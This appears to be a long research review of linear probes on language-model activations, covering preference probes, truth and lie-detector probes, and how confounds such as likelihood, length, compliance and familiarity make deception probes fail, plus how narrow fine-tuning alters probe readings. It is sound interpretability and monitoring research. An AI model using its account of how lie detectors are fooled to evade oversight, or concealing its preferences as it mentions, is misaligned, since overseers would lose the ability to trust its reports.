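The five sources differ in style as well as subject. A probe could recognise a competition problem by its notation and give it a high score because Gemma likes mathematics. Gilg and colleagues therefore refitted the probe with one source left out and compared the new weights w′ with the original weights w by their cosine,

cos(w, w′) = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖),

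which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The lowest value was 0.705, an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so no single source creates the preference vector. At least one of them does change it considerably.

The cosine between two probes' weights is only a rough guide to what the probes have in common. When the researchers fitted separate probes for seven personas, the cosines between them averaged 0.09, yet each probe predicted the other personas' utilities with an average correlation of about 0.44. Different weights can give similar predictions when the activation coordinates vary together. A more important problem here is that two probes with similar weights could both be tracking length.

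A second experiment on Gemma tested whether other directions predict preference equally well. The researchers fitted a probe and removed its direction from every activation, as Fein and colleagues removed the length direction from reward models. They then fitted a new probe to what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated the process. Accuracy on new tasks from the same topics hardly fell between rounds, but accuracy on left-out topics collapsed after the first removal. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the original direction carries the preference signal that generalises, and that later directions encode confounds specific to particular topics.

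Several directions passed the test with a random split, but most failed when the topic changed. Length could still be part of the first direction if Gemma preferred longer prompts in every topic.

Directions that failed on new topics could still follow a change of preference. Under about 20 persona prompts, the second direction predicted the new utilities almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. The third reached about 0.50 for personas with positive interests but only about 0.16 for those that reversed the model's usual preferences. Gilg and colleagues therefore claim that a preference vector exists, but not that it is the only one.

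### Changing the preference and keeping the task

A preference reversal test works like the case of the stolen donations. It changes the model's preference but not the text of the task, so the score of a probe that tracks only length or fame does not change.

In the simplest version in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the prompt told the model that it adored or hated one of eight subjects, such as cheese, cats or rainy weather. Each subject had six tasks written for it. For every task, the author measured how much the prompt changed the probe's score and the model's probability of choosing the task. The two changes had a correlation of 0.95 on tasks about the subject in the prompt and 0.65 over all tasks. The prompts changed the model's preferences so much that utilities refitted under them had a correlation of only 0.11 with the original ones. The probe predicted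 the new utilities with a correlation of 0.63.

A probe could nearly reach a correlation of 0.95 by getting the direction of each shift right, without measuring its size precisely. Suppose that "adore" prompts raise the probability of choosing a task by 0.4 on average and "hate" prompts lower it by 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each mean. Suppose also that the probe's changes have the same relative spread but are unrelated to the choices within either group. The overall correlation would still be 0.16/0.17, or 0.94.

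Other versions rule out simpler explanations, such as the probe responding to the word "cheese" in both the prompt and the task, or to the prompt's general tone. Gilg and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "You love cheese; you find math tedious" and "You love math; you find cheese tedious", which have the same words and the same mixture of enthusiasm and boredom. The tasks combined the two subjects, for example in a math problem about cheese. Across 48 such conditions, the change in the probe's score correlated at 0.88 with the change in choices on the tasks the prompts concerned. The correlation was 0.86 when the prompt was about only one subject.

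The subtlest version changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. In one copy the character was fascinated by a topic, such as talks on AI, and in the other the character found it dull. The researchers ranked 50 tasks by how much the probe's score differed between the copies. On Gemma, the matching task came first in 36 of 40 comparisons, where chance would give about one, and second to a similar task in the other four. On Qwen, it came first in 26 of 28. Across all the tasks, the correlation between the change in score and the change in choices was lower, at 0.62 for Gemma and 0.63 for Qwen, so the probe was better at identifying the affected task than at predicting every shift.

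These results are hard to explain if the preference vector tracks only fixed properties of the task. But it could still track something other than preference that depends on both the task and the prompt, such as how well the task fits the character or how predictable the request is. For example, a request about talks on AI may be more predictable after a biography that praises such talks than after one that calls them dull.

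### An evil persona

Gilg and colleagues put the most emphasis on a reversal with a character called Damien Kross, whose prompt describes him as enjoying suffering and being disgusted by constructive tasks. They took 500 harmful requests from BailBench and had a language model write a harmless counterpart on the same topic for each. They then supplied a prewritten reply that fulfilled each request and measured the probe score at the end of the reply. The table shows the average score on Gemma for the harmful versions minus the average for the harmless ones.

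| Probe fitted to | Default persona | Evil persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 | +5.67 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 | +2.22 |

Under the evil persona, Gemma's probe gave harmful exchanges the higher score. The encoder's probe, given the same conversation, did not, but its original gap shrank by 69%, so part of the change can be detected from the text alone. A persona called Aura, which claims to have an inner life, narrowed the gap in Gemma's probe without reversing it, so the presence of a persona prompt does not by itself explain the reversal.

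The clean reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the supplied reply. At the end of the user's message, the gap narrowed in both models but did not change sign, and the same happened in Qwen at the end of the reply. At the user's turn, the encoder separated harmful from harmless requests better than the preference vector. It was also competitive on true and false statements and on political ones, and an instruction to lie reversed its scores for truth. Gilg and colleagues concede that an encoder probe fitted to utilities can itself become partly evaluative. So the evidence that Gemma's probe tracks something the encoder cannot rests largely on one combination of model, topic and position.

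The likelihood of the reply could also produce that reversal. Gemma's default persona is unlikely to explain how to commit fraud, whereas Damien Kross is much more likely to do so and less likely to give a kind and useful reply. A probe that tracked how likely the reply was would therefore shift in the direction the researchers observed. The encoder does not test this explanation, because it does not calculate Gemma's probabilities.

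### Do other personas' preferences explain the predictions?

Gilg and colleagues also applied the probe fitted on the default persona to six others, including a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the default persona's, but the probe's predictions correlated with them at +0.243. They argue that a probe that only predicted the default persona's utilities could do no better than the correlation between the two personas' utilities. Probes beat that baseline in all 42 pairings of a training persona with a different test persona.

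The argument works for a probe that reproduces the default utilities perfectly or with unrelated errors. A probe that reads some causes of those utilities better than others can beat the baseline without following the persona at all. Let f be a fixed property that both personas like and h the harmlessness of a task, independent and each with variance 1. Suppose the utilities are

default: f + h

evil: f − 1.35h.

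The default and evil utilities have a correlation of −0.147. A probe whose score is always f + 0.27h, whatever persona is active, would predict the default utilities with a correlation of 0.867, the same as Gemma's probe, and the evil ones with a correlation of +0.365. The reversal tests show that the preference vector's scores do change with the prompt, so a fixed score doesn't fully explain them. But f could be length or familiarity, and the comparison would not detect it. Comparing the +0.243 with the correlation from activations recorded without the persona prompt would show how much of it comes from following the persona.

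The size of the effect also seems to depend on the set-up. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* tested a sadist persona with the same name and a similar prompt, and its probe's predictions had a correlation of −0.16 with the persona's utilities. The same probe reached 0.73 for a literary aesthete and 0.74 for a practical Midwesterner.

Each probe's scores partly track the preferences of the persona it was trained on, even when the prompt uses a different one. Among persona pairs that excluded the default persona, predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities, but only at 0.43 with those of the persona in the prompt. This would be expected if the probes picked up a mixture of preference and fixed properties of the tasks, although they may also have learned preference features specific to their training personas.

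Training on more personas helped. With the number of tasks held at 2,000, the average correlation on a new persona rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. A plausible reason is that a fixed property of a task predicts its utility less reliably once different personas disagree about the tasks, so the regression gives that property less weight. (The study also tests personas that fine-tuning had built into the weights, where the results were less consistent.)

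### True statements and likely ones

The preference vector also separates true from false statements, although it wasn't trained on labels for truth. Gilg and colleagues used 500 of each from CREAK, a collection of commonsense claims about people, places and things. They presented the statements either as something the user asked the model to say or as the model's answer to a question. True statements scored higher on average, by about 1.9 standard deviations (Cohen's d) for Gemma and 1.27 for Qwen. If the scores are normally distributed, a random true statement scores higher than a random false one 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen.

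They present this as a sign that the vector generalises to new kinds of preference. A model trained to be honest may well prefer to say true things, but it also tends to assign them higher probability. The researchers could have strengthened that link by keeping only statements that both models judged correctly all three times. When a model judges a claim so reliably, the true version is usually also the expected one. Prompting Gemma to adopt a compulsively lying personality reversed the separation, from +1.9 to −1.84, but such a prompt makes false statements more probable as well as more fitting. The separation could therefore reflect preference, truth, likelihood or a mixture of them. Research on truth probes has examined this problem more directly.

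In the comments on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a reader similarly suggested that the probe might be detecting which text the answer is likely to focus on. The reader proposed asking the model to select one of two statements about Abraham Lincoln, one true and one false, to see whether the method worked equally well on choices that had little to do with wanting. The author replied that the probe is applied to one task at a time, outside any choice, so it cannot compare two options.

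That reply rules out a probe that detects which of two options the model is about to name, but the probe could still be detecting how readily the model will start the single task it has been given. Every task in the set is a request, and the activation comes from just before the model responds. Readiness to continue a text could influence both that activation and the model's earlier choices.

### Steering works in Gemma, and removal changes little

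To test whether the vector influences choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other. At layer 23 of Gemma, this raised the probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to 0.99 as the strength increased from −6% to +6% of the average activation norm. A random direction at the same strength had no effect. They used 150 pairs, each in both orders, and got similar results whether the tasks were harmful or harmless. They chose the layer using a mostly separate set of 50 pairs but settled on the 6% limit after seeing the main results.

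The shift in the forum write-up was only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where Gemma was already undecided. The layer may account for much of the difference, because steering works best between layers 17 and 26 and the write-up's probe came from layer 31, close to where preferences are easiest to decode. Under six persona prompts, steering at layer 23 moved the probability from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average, so the effect does not depend on the default persona.

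The random direction shows that disturbance alone does not produce these shifts, but it cannot show that preference is responsible. A direction for familiarity or expectedness might also make the model do one task instead of the other, so comparing the vector with such directions at equal strength would be more informative.

Qwen's probe decoded utilities better than Gemma's did at the steered layer (0.946 against 0.874), but steering changed the choice probability by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma. Much larger steering strengths did not help. The pilot covered only ten pairs and six layers. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a selection of its subnetworks, and earlier work suggests that single directions steer such models weakly. The failure could therefore lie in the steering method, but there is no positive evidence that Qwen's choices depend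 on the vector.

Even Gemma can choose between tasks without this direction. Gilg and colleagues removed it from every token while the model compared two tasks, and 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same, including when they removed it at layer 23. When they removed a random direction instead, 75% to 96% of choices stayed the same, depending on which of five directions they removed. They suggest that Gemma can do without the direction because many others also contribute to the choice. They also mention that one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the activation to matter, but the random directions were just as small, and removing them did change choices.

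Steering shows that the vector can control Gemma's choices, but the removal experiment gives no evidence that ordinary choices depend on it. Another experiment shows that the token the probe reads from matters. When the researchers replaced its activation with one from the same pair in reverse order, the model switched its choice in about 84% of a sample of cases. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, it still switched in 31%, which suggests that the token partly records a position, such as "the second task". But they replaced the whole activation, so the result does not show that the preference vector caused the switch.

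### Length, word frequency and familiarity

Gilg and colleagues report no control for prompt length, word frequency, entity familiarity or text likelihood. The only nuisance variable they name for statistical removal is the source dataset, and they report no result for it. Randomizing the order of the options addresses position, and holding out topics and datasets catches some differences in format, but neither measures these four properties.

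Some surface features of the tasks may well vary with preference in these data. The three tasks listed as Gemma's favourites are all instructions to write something, including a comic story set in the television series *Outlander*. The three least-preferred tasks are all direct questions, such as how to bribe employees. Three examples from each end are too few to establish a pattern across 6,000 tasks, but a regression of preference on length, sentence type, word frequency and the familiarity of any names would show how strongly these features are related to preference.

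The reversal tests cannot replace that regression because they measure only changes in the score. In the two-coordinate example, an instruction that turned a preferred item into a dispreferred one would lower the score by the same amount whether the item was famous or obscure, because familiarity contributes equally to the score before and after the instruction. The probe would therefore pass the cheese and biography tests, even though its score would also rise if the model merely became familiar with an item it had not known.

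## What truth and lie-detector probes showed about the same confounds

Gilg and colleagues' results on true statements leave open whether a probe detects truth or likelihood, a question researchers had already asked about truth probes. A truth probe is a linear probe fitted to distinguish true statements from false ones, and a lie detector applies the same method to a model's own replies. Researchers can check both against known facts, so confounds are easier to expose in them than in value probes.

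### Early critiques

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann took probes that could separate true statements from false ones and tested them on negated statements, where they failed. A probe that detected truth should have reversed its classification when a statement was negated, so these probes had probably learned something else about the training statements.

Farquhar and others, in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, examined methods that search for a truth direction without labels. These methods can therefore end up with the direction for any property that splits the examples cleanly in two. When the researchers added a distractor, such as a random word at the end of each example, the methods often found the distractor's direction instead of the truth direction.

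In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark tested likelihood as a confound by training a probe to distinguish likely text from unlikely text and applying it to true and false statements. The probe did better than chance where true statements were usually likelier than false ones, and poorly where truth and likelihood did not match. Probes trained on truth did better, so likelihood could not fully explain their success. But the test used short, isolated statements, and in a conversation, a system prompt or earlier turns can make a false reply the likely one.

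### Three tests that set truth against a confound

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test so far in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They built three sets of reply pairs. Each pair has one true reply and one false reply, and the false reply always has more of some property that usually accompanies truth.

The likelihood set uses a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a right one. The conversation already contains many rounds, most with wrong answers, so the model assigns a high probability to another wrong answer. The next question might be whether 11 is prime. Across 100 pairs, the true answer had an average log-likelihood of −4.38 and the false one −0.001, which correspond to probabilities of about 1.2% and 99.9%. The false answer was more likely in every pair.

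The persona-belief set also has 100 pairs. Its prompts describe a character, such as Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and allow the reply to agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, therefore contradicts her belief without breaking any instruction.

The compliance set has 200 pairs of answers. Each prompt requires a particular format, such as a number in square brackets, and the true answer breaks the format while the false one follows it. For 7 + 6, the true answer appears as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]".

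Von Klinski and colleagues refitted eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and tested them on these sets. All are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data. The results below are AUROC values for Llama-3.3-70B. A probe that detects truth should score close to 1, and one that detects only the competing property should score close to 0.

| What the probe learned to separate | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
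|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, as plain text | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest, by logistic regression | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful, by principal components | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
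| Honest and deceptive replies, measured at the answer to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Every probe failed at least one test. The compliance set was the hardest, and most probes ranked its false replies above the true ones so consistently that they must have been detecting something systematic. The last probe in the table looks like an exception only because its sign is reversed. With the sign flipped, it would score 1.000 for persona belief and 0.044 for compliance, much like the probe above it.

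The researchers suggest that compliance and truth go together because developers train models to be honest, so a false reply also departs from what the model was trained to do. The test can't distinguish this from a more general signal that something is wrong with a reply, which a misplaced bracket might trigger as strongly as a wrong sum.

The results also depend on the model. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt scored 0.032 for compliance on Llama, 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4. The method was the same each time, so we cannot tell from the method alone which confounds a probe has picked up in a particular model.

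### Lies told in character

The three sets are small and artificial, and most of their questions are about simple arithmetic. Von Klinski and colleagues built them to explain failures on a larger dataset, in which models play characters who are wrong about the world, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. That dataset has 15 characters and 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Three models answered each question twice, truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely in character.

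On Llama, six of the nine versions of the earlier probes separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer came after the assistant prompt and every false one after a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. Likelihood was also a good guide to which answer was true, since the true answer was the likelier one in 83.1% of pairs, on average across the characters.

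To remove the difference in prompts, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt. As a control, they also placed both after the assistant prompt.

| Probe (Llama-3.3-70B) | Original prompts | Both after the character's prompt | Both after the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
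| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |

The control is needed because moving an answer to another prompt gives the model text it didn't write there, which might disturb any probe. The high scores in the last column show that this isn't the main problem. The first two probes fail when the true answer follows the character's prompt, where it is both less likely and out of character.

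These three confounds don't explain every failure. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests with scores of at least 0.99, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. One possible reason is that the follow-up question also addresses the character. A flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is round has told a lie from the character's point of view.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe. A third of its training examples are true and false statements in a chat, and another third are negated statements. In the remaining third, the system prompt tells the model to give a wrong answer. For example, it may tell the model to answer "No" to every question before the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest. The obedient but false reply receives more than 99% of their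 combined probability, so the true reply in these examples is both unlikely and disobedient.

The earlier two-coordinate example shows why this works. Replacing a third of its items with ones where familiarity and preference disagree reduces the share of items where they agree from 80% to 53%, and the discriminant's weight on familiarity falls from 0.625 to about 0.04.

The new probe scored 1.000 on all three sets in Llama. As the researchers point out, this is weak evidence, because they designed the training data to remove these confounds. The character dataset is a better test, since its questions and prompts look nothing like the training examples. When both answers followed the character's prompt, the probe scored 0.976, compared with 0.885 for the probe trained on statements in a chat. A version without the chemical symbols did equally well, so most of that gain came from the forced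 answers. The new probe's average was at least 0.900 in all three models, although its score for one character, a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books, dropped to 0.693 in Gemma 3.

### Falsehoods that nobody means as lies

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on standards of evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, tests for the opposite error. It uses two published deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B, one trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest and the other on role-play with a reason to lie, and a set of replies that read like lies but deceive no one. For example, the model plays an actor rehearsing the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week", or translates a false excuse into Spanish.

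Every reply in these tests counts as honest, so any reply that a probe flags as dishonest is a false positive. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the replies in four tests, including sarcasm, recital and a game called "Wrong Answers Only". They flagged less than 36% of the replies in the translation and paraphrase tests. The role-play probe flagged 96% of a medieval peasant's statements about the world, while the other probe flagged 4%.

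Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, false content or talk about deception, but not to an intention to deceive. The variation between tests supports this conclusion, since reciting an excuse and translating one involve equally little deception. The low rates are harder to interpret. The probes also did well on statements by an alien visitor, but in the published example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so the probe had no falsehood to detect.

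The two studies also use different definitions of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any reply that contradicts what the default assistant would say, even if the model is playing a part, because a user may be misled either way. Under that definition, flagging a sarcastic falsehood is correct, but Gupta and colleagues count it as an error. The label therefore depends on whose belief the researchers decide matters, even though the facts are not in dispute.

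### Six surface features that predict truth

Confounds can also enter through the benchmark. TruthfulQA is a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. In its current version, 790 questions each come with one correct answer and one incorrect answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tried to pick the correct answers without looking at the questions. They described each answer by six numbers, a set they call SURFACE6:

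- the number of negation words
- whether the answer begins with a negation
- the proportion of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average length of a word
- the proportion of words that are different from one another

A logistic regression on these six numbers classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. The researchers kept the two answers to each question in the same part of the data, which avoids the fault that distorted Kirin's first results. The count of negation words mattered most, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. Negation is partly a legitimate cue, because the natural reply to a misconception is often that something does not happen. But a probe trained on these answers can learn to favour negation whether or not it learns anything about truth.

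The AUROC of the six features varied widely across other benchmarks. It was 0.973 on HaluEval QA, where false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, and 0.509 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

Namjoo and colleagues also checked whether probes pick up these clues. They trained linear classifiers on TruthfulQA, using the internal representations of nine models. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer was longer, hedged and negated, and the true one was a bare assertion. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in only 26.7% of pairs, and the one for Phi-3.5-mini in 43.5%. On 131 pairs written without regard to the six features, the same classifiers scored 63.4% and 61.1%.

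The researchers then removed the pairs that most strengthened the surface pattern. On the 476 pairs that remained, the six features had an AUROC of only 0.528. Training on this reduced set raised accuracy on the reversed pairs to 45.0% for Llama and 58.0% for Phi. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly, and none did significantly worse on the ordinary pairs. Llama's classifier still scored below chance on the reversed pairs, so removing the pattern the six features detect did not remove everything the classifier had been using.

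Researchers could run the same audit on preference data, since the audit needs only the text of the replies. Kirin's tests of length and activation norm on HH-RLHF were a small version of it, but they did not include negation or hedging, and raters may well have preferences about both.

### Familiarity and the stability of a model's answers

Researchers working on truth probes have studied familiarity less than likelihood. The closest work is *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), which tests how easily a model stops treating a true statement as true when other claims count as true. Some of those claims concern fictional things the model has probably read about, such as Bikini Bottom, a city in a children's cartoon. Others concern invented things it can't have read about, such as the city of Norminsk.

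In the first version of the experiment, 21 models read 100 such claims and then judged whether a true statement was true, false or neither. A retraction occurs when a model that previously called the statement true no longer does. The table shows the median share of retractions after different kinds of claims. The researchers built one set of invented claims to resemble real statements in spelling and another to resemble the fictional ones.

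| Subject | Invented, spelled like real statements | Invented, spelled like fictional ones | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 51% | 53% | 27% |
| Definitions of words | 49% | 67% | 34% |

In the second version, the researchers refitted a truth probe with the fictional or invented claims labelled true and counted retractions, meaning true statements that the probe no longer classified as true. The share of true statements retracted stayed below 2% for cities, below 4% for medical uses of drugs and below 8% for definitions. The invented claims often caused at least as many retractions as the fictional ones, but the numbers were so small that the order varied.

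The two versions differ too much to show that unfamiliar material disturbs a model's answers but not its representations. In the first, the model gets 100 strange claims before it answers. In the second, it gets only the statement itself, so its activations are the same as before and only the labels used to fit the probe change. A closer comparison would apply an unchanged probe to activations recorded after the model had processed the claims.

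The study also varied the familiarity of the surrounding claims, not of the statement being tested. There is some evidence about the statement's own familiarity, since in 15 of the 21 models the retracted statements included a group about rare or obscure concepts. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that context rarely has much effect on well-known entities. Dies and colleagues describe as exploratory their analysis of these groups, which a language model proposed.

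The larger risk for value probes is that unfamiliar names change the model's answers, because the model's choices between options are the probe's labels. If a page of unfamiliar names can make a model withdraw half of its judgments about cities, unfamiliar names elsewhere in a prompt might also change those choices.

A truth probe's score can also shift with context. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama-3.3-70B to play historical figures and used probes to score statements that are now known to be false. Some were claims the figure would have believed, such as the view in Darwin's time that an ether carries light, and others were claims on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. For all 15 characters, the claims the figure would have believed kept higher scores than the others, although the prompts changed the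 model's overall representation of truth only a little. Because both groups are false, the difference can't be explained by truth, but it can be explained by likelihood, since Darwin is more likely to endorse the ether than a claim nobody held in his time. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

### Evidence that a probe can survive these tests

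Some suspected correlates turn out not to matter. An earlier study had found that models are less certain of the next token when they lie, which suggested that deception probes might only be detecting uncertainty. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested this in four sizes of Gemma 3. It measured uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

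Before collecting data, Kumar chose two results that would count as evidence that entropy explained the probes' accuracy: a correlation above 0.8 between probe score and entropy, and a drop of more than 0.10 in AUROC after statistically removing entropy. The strongest correlation was 0.454 and the largest drop was 0.004, so entropy explains almost none of these probes' accuracy.

That result does not extend to likelihood, which differs from entropy. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The entropy is 0.33 nats whichever word comes next, but the likelihood is nine times as high for "yes" as for "no". A probe could therefore detect likelihood perfectly and still pass a test that checks only whether it detects entropy.

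The test also can't show that the probes detect deception, because the system prompt provided a much stronger clue. In Kumar's main dataset, the honest and deceptive examples differ only in whether that prompt asks for a true or a false answer. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer anyway. The probe for the 27-billion-parameter model separated these from honest examples with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 1.000 for examples in which the model gave a false answer. The probe was detecting the instruction, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than whether the reply was false.

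More encouragingly, Kumar found that training probes on several styles helps them work on new ones. Probes trained on ordinary replies did badly when the model spoke like a pirate, a child or a poet, and the largest model's probe fell to chance. Kumar then added replies in four styles to the training data and tested the probes on four others, including slang and sarcasm. The average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The activations therefore already contained the information, but the original training data was too uniform for the probes to isolate it.

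Varying the style helps because style then no longer predicts the label. It doesn't remove other clues that predict the label in every style, such as the instruction to deceive here. Probes trained without the extra styles also transferred poorly between kinds of deception. In the largest model, the probe trained on instructions scored 0.147 on examples where the model contradicted its own earlier belief, far below chance. A value probe trained on several templates might likewise work on a new template but fail on a new kind of choice.

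### Where the comparison with truth breaks down

Setting a confound against the label also works for value probes, and the results above are a reason to run such tests separately in every model, especially for likelihood. Truth is easier to study in this respect because whether a city is in Russia, for example, does not depend on the model, the prompt or the length of the sentence. Preference labels usually come from the model's own choices, which can depend on all three.

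This changes what balanced data can achieve. Suppose that long descriptions have s = +1 and short ones s = −1, that v is how much the model values an outcome, and that its choices also favour longer descriptions, so that the fitted utility is

m = v + 0.5s.

If a researcher selects options so that long and short descriptions have the same distribution of fitted utilities, length alone does not predict utility, and a surface-only baseline performs at chance. Equivalent balancing would remove the reason for a truth probe to use length, but the value probe still has a reason because length biases its labels. For example, a long and a short option that both have a fitted utility of 1 have values v of 0.5 and 1.5. A probe that detected only v would get both fitted utilities wrong, while one that added 0.5s would get both exactly right. Regression will therefore give length a weight of 0.5, and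 accuracy on new options will be perfect if their labels contain the same bias.

Testing against these labels can't show whether the labels depend on wording. To find out, the researcher has to describe the same outcome in different words and ask the model to choose again. If the utility changes, the label depends on the wording.

Lie detection falls between truth and preference. To find out what each model believed, Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to every question and dropped the questions on which the assistant disagreed with the facts. Their labels therefore depend partly on the model's behaviour, but can be checked against the facts. Preferences have no such outside check. If a model chooses a kayak over a book, a researcher can test whether that choice is consistent with its other choices, but has no correct answer to compare it with.

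Lie detectors and value probes should also respond differently to prompts that give the model a character to play. A lie detector of the kind von Klinski and colleagues want should ignore the character, because the facts stay the same. A value probe should follow the character if the model's choices do, and Gilg and colleagues treat this as a success. This difference makes it much harder to rule out that a value probe is detecting compliance with the prompt rather than preference. A researcher can tell a model to answer "No" and still know that the true answer is "Yes". But if the prompt tells the model that it loves cheese, its preference may really change, and the new preference agrees with the instruction. A probe that detected only which task the prompt favours would therefore do well in most of the reversal tests described earlier. A prompt modelled on the one about Nora, which describes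 someone else's tastes and leaves the model free to ignore them, would come closer to separating preference from compliance.

Negation, which exposed flaws in the first truth probes, is also less useful for preferences. Adding "not" to a true statement makes it false, so a researcher can produce a matching example with a known label for every item. The label for "You do not receive a kayak" isn't known in advance. A model that ranks receiving a kayak highly might rank this sentence low, or it might treat it as neutral because not receiving a kayak is normal. The researcher has to ask the model how it ranks the new sentence, and the answer may again depend on the wording.

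## How narrow fine-tuning changes what a probe reads

Repeating the choice questions is also the most direct way to find out whether further training has changed a model's preferences. But this takes thousands of questions, and a model trained to conceal a preference may not answer honestly. Probes, which look quicker and more trustworthy, are least reliable after narrow fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples about one subject or behaviour) because such examples repeat the same names and phrases.

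To make the comparison, researchers can fit a probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned one (a frozen probe), or fit a new probe on the fine-tuned model's activations (a refitted probe). The two methods fail for different reasons.

### From repeated text to a different score

The model ranks the lighthouse society last in the invented set of charities, and the society rarely appears in the model's training data. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on 2,000 news items about the society, each about 80 words long, that neither praise nor criticise it. Every item names the society, and the same phrases about lamps and keepers recur.

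Training on this text raises the probability the model gives to the name, the phrases, and texts of this length and layout. It also teaches the model facts about the society. As a result, the model's activations at the society's name start to resemble those for entities that were already familiar to it. This fits Brzezinka's comparison of models before and after additional Polish training, in which the familiarity signal followed the fame of Polish names more closely afterwards. If the probe gives familiarity a positive weight, the society's score rises, and the developer may conclude that the model now cares about lighthouses.

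### An experiment that varied only exposure

Training on neutral facts can also change which answer a model favours. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, invented 50 pairs of people and trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on sentences about them. Every run started from the original model and used 40 sentences per person. Some sentences linked the person to one of two invented institutions, and the rest stated a neutral fact. In the balanced version, each person had two sentences about each institution. In the most unbalanced version, one member of each pair had 28 sentences about the first institution and two about the second, and the other member had the reverse.

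The test question gave a short biography of each person and asked which one fitted a description. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so it didn't help identify the right person. For each name, the researchers calculated the average log-probability per token, then subtracted the right name's figure from the wrong name's. The table shows how much larger this margin was when the biographies mentioned the institution that training had linked to the wrong person than when they mentioned the other institution.

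| Model | Balanced training | Half the maximum imbalance | Maximum imbalance | Mean slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The slope was positive in all nine runs, three for each model, but the size of the effect differed greatly. If both names have three tokens, changing the institution multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong person by about 5.4 in Ministral after the most unbalanced training, but by 1.2 in Llama.

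Tong and colleagues use "preference" to mean the probability of a name as an answer, so the experiment does not show that the models valued one person more. It varied how often a person appeared with an institution, not how often the person appeared overall. It also didn't measure activations, so it doesn't show how a probe would respond. But it does show that researchers can't assume exposure leaves a model's choices unchanged. If exposure affects those choices, it also affects the labels for a refitted probe.

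### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning also changes the activations for text unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Other researchers had trained some of the rest to give bad medical advice or play a word-guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

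The researchers ran each pair of models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the activations in the middle layer at the first five tokens. At each position, they calculated the average difference

δ = mean of (h_after − h_before).

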